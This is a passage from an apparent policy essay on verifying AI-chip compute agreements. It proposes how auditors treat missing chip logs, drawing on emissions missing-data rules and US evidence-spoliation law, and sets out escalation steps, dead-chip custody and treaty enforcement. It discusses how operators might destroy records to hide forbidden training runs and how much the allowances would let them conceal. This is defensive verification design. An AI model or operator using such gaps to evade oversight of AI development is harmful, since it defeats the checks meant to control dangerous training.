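| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

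"Recent" here means the last 720 hours of valid data. According to FindLaw's *§ 40.75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the plant recalculates its share of valid data for every hour of a gap, so a long outage can push it into a worse row of the table. Under a separate provision in the eCFR, a plant with no earlier valid data must report the highest potential value at once. But a plant that can show its pollution controls were working during the gap may use lower values.

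The system works without anyone deciding whether the plant was honest. Plants need an emission allowance for every ton they report, so high substitute values cost them money and give them a reason to repair their monitors. An auditor of chip records could copy the milder treatment given to plants with working controls. If signed records from neighbouring chips show when a missing chip failed, the auditor would count it as working only until then.

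The percentages themselves would be much too lenient for chips. With 5 per cent of its records missing, the example site could hide 39 per cent of a threshold run and still be in the most favourable row. It would reach the last row only with 20 per cent missing, which is enough to hide one and a half runs.

The comparison also fails in more basic ways. Under eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, a plant substitutes data only for hours when it burns fuel, so someone has to know from another source whether it was running. When a chip has no log, whether it was running is often what is in dispute. Sulphur dioxide does the same harm whatever the electricity was for, while an hour of computing matters to the auditor only if it belonged to a forbidden run. Most of the substitute values also come from the plant's own history, so under a similar rule a chip operator could get low values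 by keeping activity low for a month before destroying its records. Assuming that chips with missing records ran at full speed avoids this last problem.

### How US courts treat lost electronic evidence

Emissions law sets how much to count for a missing record, but not when to conclude that somebody is guilty. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers that question for electronic evidence that a party to a lawsuit should have kept.

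The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The harshest measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The court may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour, according to the text published by the legal blog e-Discovery Team.

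Before the rule changed in December 2015, many courts imposed severe sanctions for mere negligence. The committee that drafted the change explicitly rejected this practice, according to the National Law Review. Allman (2024) describes the new standard as "specific intent" and says it also covers remedies so severe that they amount to a sanction. Under the same standard for chip records, an operator with badly maintained logs might have to pay for extra inspections, but the auditor couldn't infer a forbidden run from carelessness alone.

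According to the American Association for Justice, an organisation of trial lawyers, the party asking for sanctions has to show that the conditions of the rule are met. This requirement would be a serious weakness in a chip audit, because a litigant can demand emails and question witnesses under oath to establish intent, while an auditor may have only a dead chip. A covert operator that destroyed its logs carefully would usually escape the harshest inference. The auditor therefore also needs the loss allowance, which limits how much an operator can hide even when nobody can prove intent.

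Rule 37(e) also covers only losses that happen after a party has a duty to preserve the information. That duty normally arises when a lawsuit is foreseeable, but an operator of logged chips would have to keep its records from the first day. Finally, the rule covers only electronic information. In a US court, throwing away the chip itself could fall under the older law on physical evidence, and some federal courts have accepted negligence as enough for an adverse inference under that law.

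### Refusing to cooperate and being unable to

Shavit regards refusal to take part in verification as a sign of guilt. This is reasonable, because otherwise a guilty operator could refuse to avoid being caught. But a record can also be missing because the chip has died, and that isn't a refusal.

The difficulty of telling faults from cheating is known as the *attribution problem*. A hash mismatch looks the same whether the operator swapped the data, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the auditor's software had an error. Detection won't deter cheating if the auditor always accepts malfunction as an excuse, but treating every fault as a breach will soon destroy the agreement through false accusations. A hundred honest sites like the example would produce about 45,000 dead chips a year, which is more disputes than any treaty could survive. Escalating too quickly is a real danger. Before the invasion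 of Iraq in 2003, US and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded from ambiguous evidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

The two positions are compatible if the agreement separates what operators can promise from what they can't. Operators can't promise that their chips won't break, but they can all report a failure, keep the broken chip and let inspectors examine it, so refusing to do any of these can fairly count against them. Both sides should also run the system for a trial period without penalties to find out which faults are common and what causes them.

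### An escalation sequence

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with requests for clarification and escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, precautionary pauses and partial penalties. The sequence below adapts this to missing records. Its deadlines are illustrative and run from the day the record should have existed.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | Who has to prove what |
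|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 3 | The operator reports the chip, its last valid record and the likely cause | The operator, that it reported on time |
| Preservation | Day 3 | The operator seals the dead chip and stops deleting related data | The operator, that nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Extra sampling | Day 14 | Inspectors check chips that shared a server or job with the missing one | The auditor, only that it has a stated reason |
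| Fuller disclosure | Day 30 | The operator puts job records and training transcripts into the sealed checking environment | The auditor, that the gaps exceed the allowance or contradict other evidence; then the operator, what the chips were doing |
| Finding | Day 60 | The auditor classifies the gap | The auditor, any claim of deliberate destruction or forbidden training |

The operator has to prove facts under its control, while the auditor has to prove guilt. Most gaps would require no step beyond preservation, because a few failed chips fit easily within the allowance.

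Extra sampling works well because the auditor can focus on the chips that shared a job with the missing ones. If half of those chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, checking five gives a 97 per cent chance of finding some. A random sample of the whole site would need 22 checks for a 95 per cent chance. These investigations also take up the operator's time and money, which Baker and colleagues see as a useful incentive to keep good records. They draw a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which may respond to some ambiguous findings by having a nuclear site's whole inventory taken again.

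If the operator explains a gap, the auditor removes its chip-days from the running total. Unexplained gaps within the allowance stay in the total but carry no penalty. Above the allowance, the penalty could rise with how much the gaps could hide. If they could hide half a threshold run, the operator would pay half the penalty for a full one. This stops an operator from splitting a large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. Destroying the evidence of a full run would also carry the same penalty as being caught with it. An operator whose logs burned in a real fire could avoid the penalty with evidence from its insurer and the fire brigade.

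### Keeping dead chips as evidence

A dead chip may be the only remaining evidence of what it did, so the operator mustn't repair it, reinstall its firmware or throw it away. If it still responds, the operator should keep it powered until the auditor has read any records in its ordinary memory. Otherwise, a technician can photograph the chip in its slot, remove the whole board with its flash memory and put it in a numbered tamper-evident bag. A replacement can go into the slot the same day, so the server is down only briefly.

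Everyone who takes the chip afterwards should sign for it. Shavit's supply-chain rule makes the last holder responsible for a missing chip, and it would also cover a dead chip that goes missing between the data centre and the repair shop. Scher and Thiergart recommend using unique identifiers to confirm that every chip is accounted for. At each inspection, the working, sealed and returned chips should therefore add up to the number on the register.

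The 110 boards fit on a few shelves, so storing them isn't much of a burden. Warranty deadlines are a bigger problem, so if inspectors haven't examined a sealed chip within, say, 30 days, the operator should be free to return it and let the manufacturer examine it instead.

### Domestic regulators and treaties

A domestic regulator can rely on courts to make this sequence work. A statute could require operators to explain missing chip-days, impose fines on those that don't, and let them appeal. A criminal conviction would still require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so prosecutors would need evidence of a deliberate act, not just an excess of missing records.

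Rival states have no court that both must obey, so arms-control agreements have often used a standing commission of experts from both sides to clear up ambiguities quickly. Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues commits states to a dispute process meant to minimise unnecessary "protective actions" against one another. It also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, but the other states still have to decide whether the missing chips trained anything. Because a member of the draft's executive council can block a challenge inspection, extra sampling and disclosure should start automatically, without a vote, once missing chip-days exceed the allowance.

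A treaty also has to cover what happens during the investigation. The example site could finish five threshold runs in the 60 days before a finding. A precautionary pause would prevent this, but pausing the whole site would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. A regulator might accept the risk and punish the company afterwards, but a state that fears a decisive military disadvantage probably wouldn't. If switching off the suspect chips isn't enough, Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down the whole facility as a last resort, which is practical because its operator can cut the power from a single point. A shutdown would be too late if the operator had already finished the model and copied it elsewhere.
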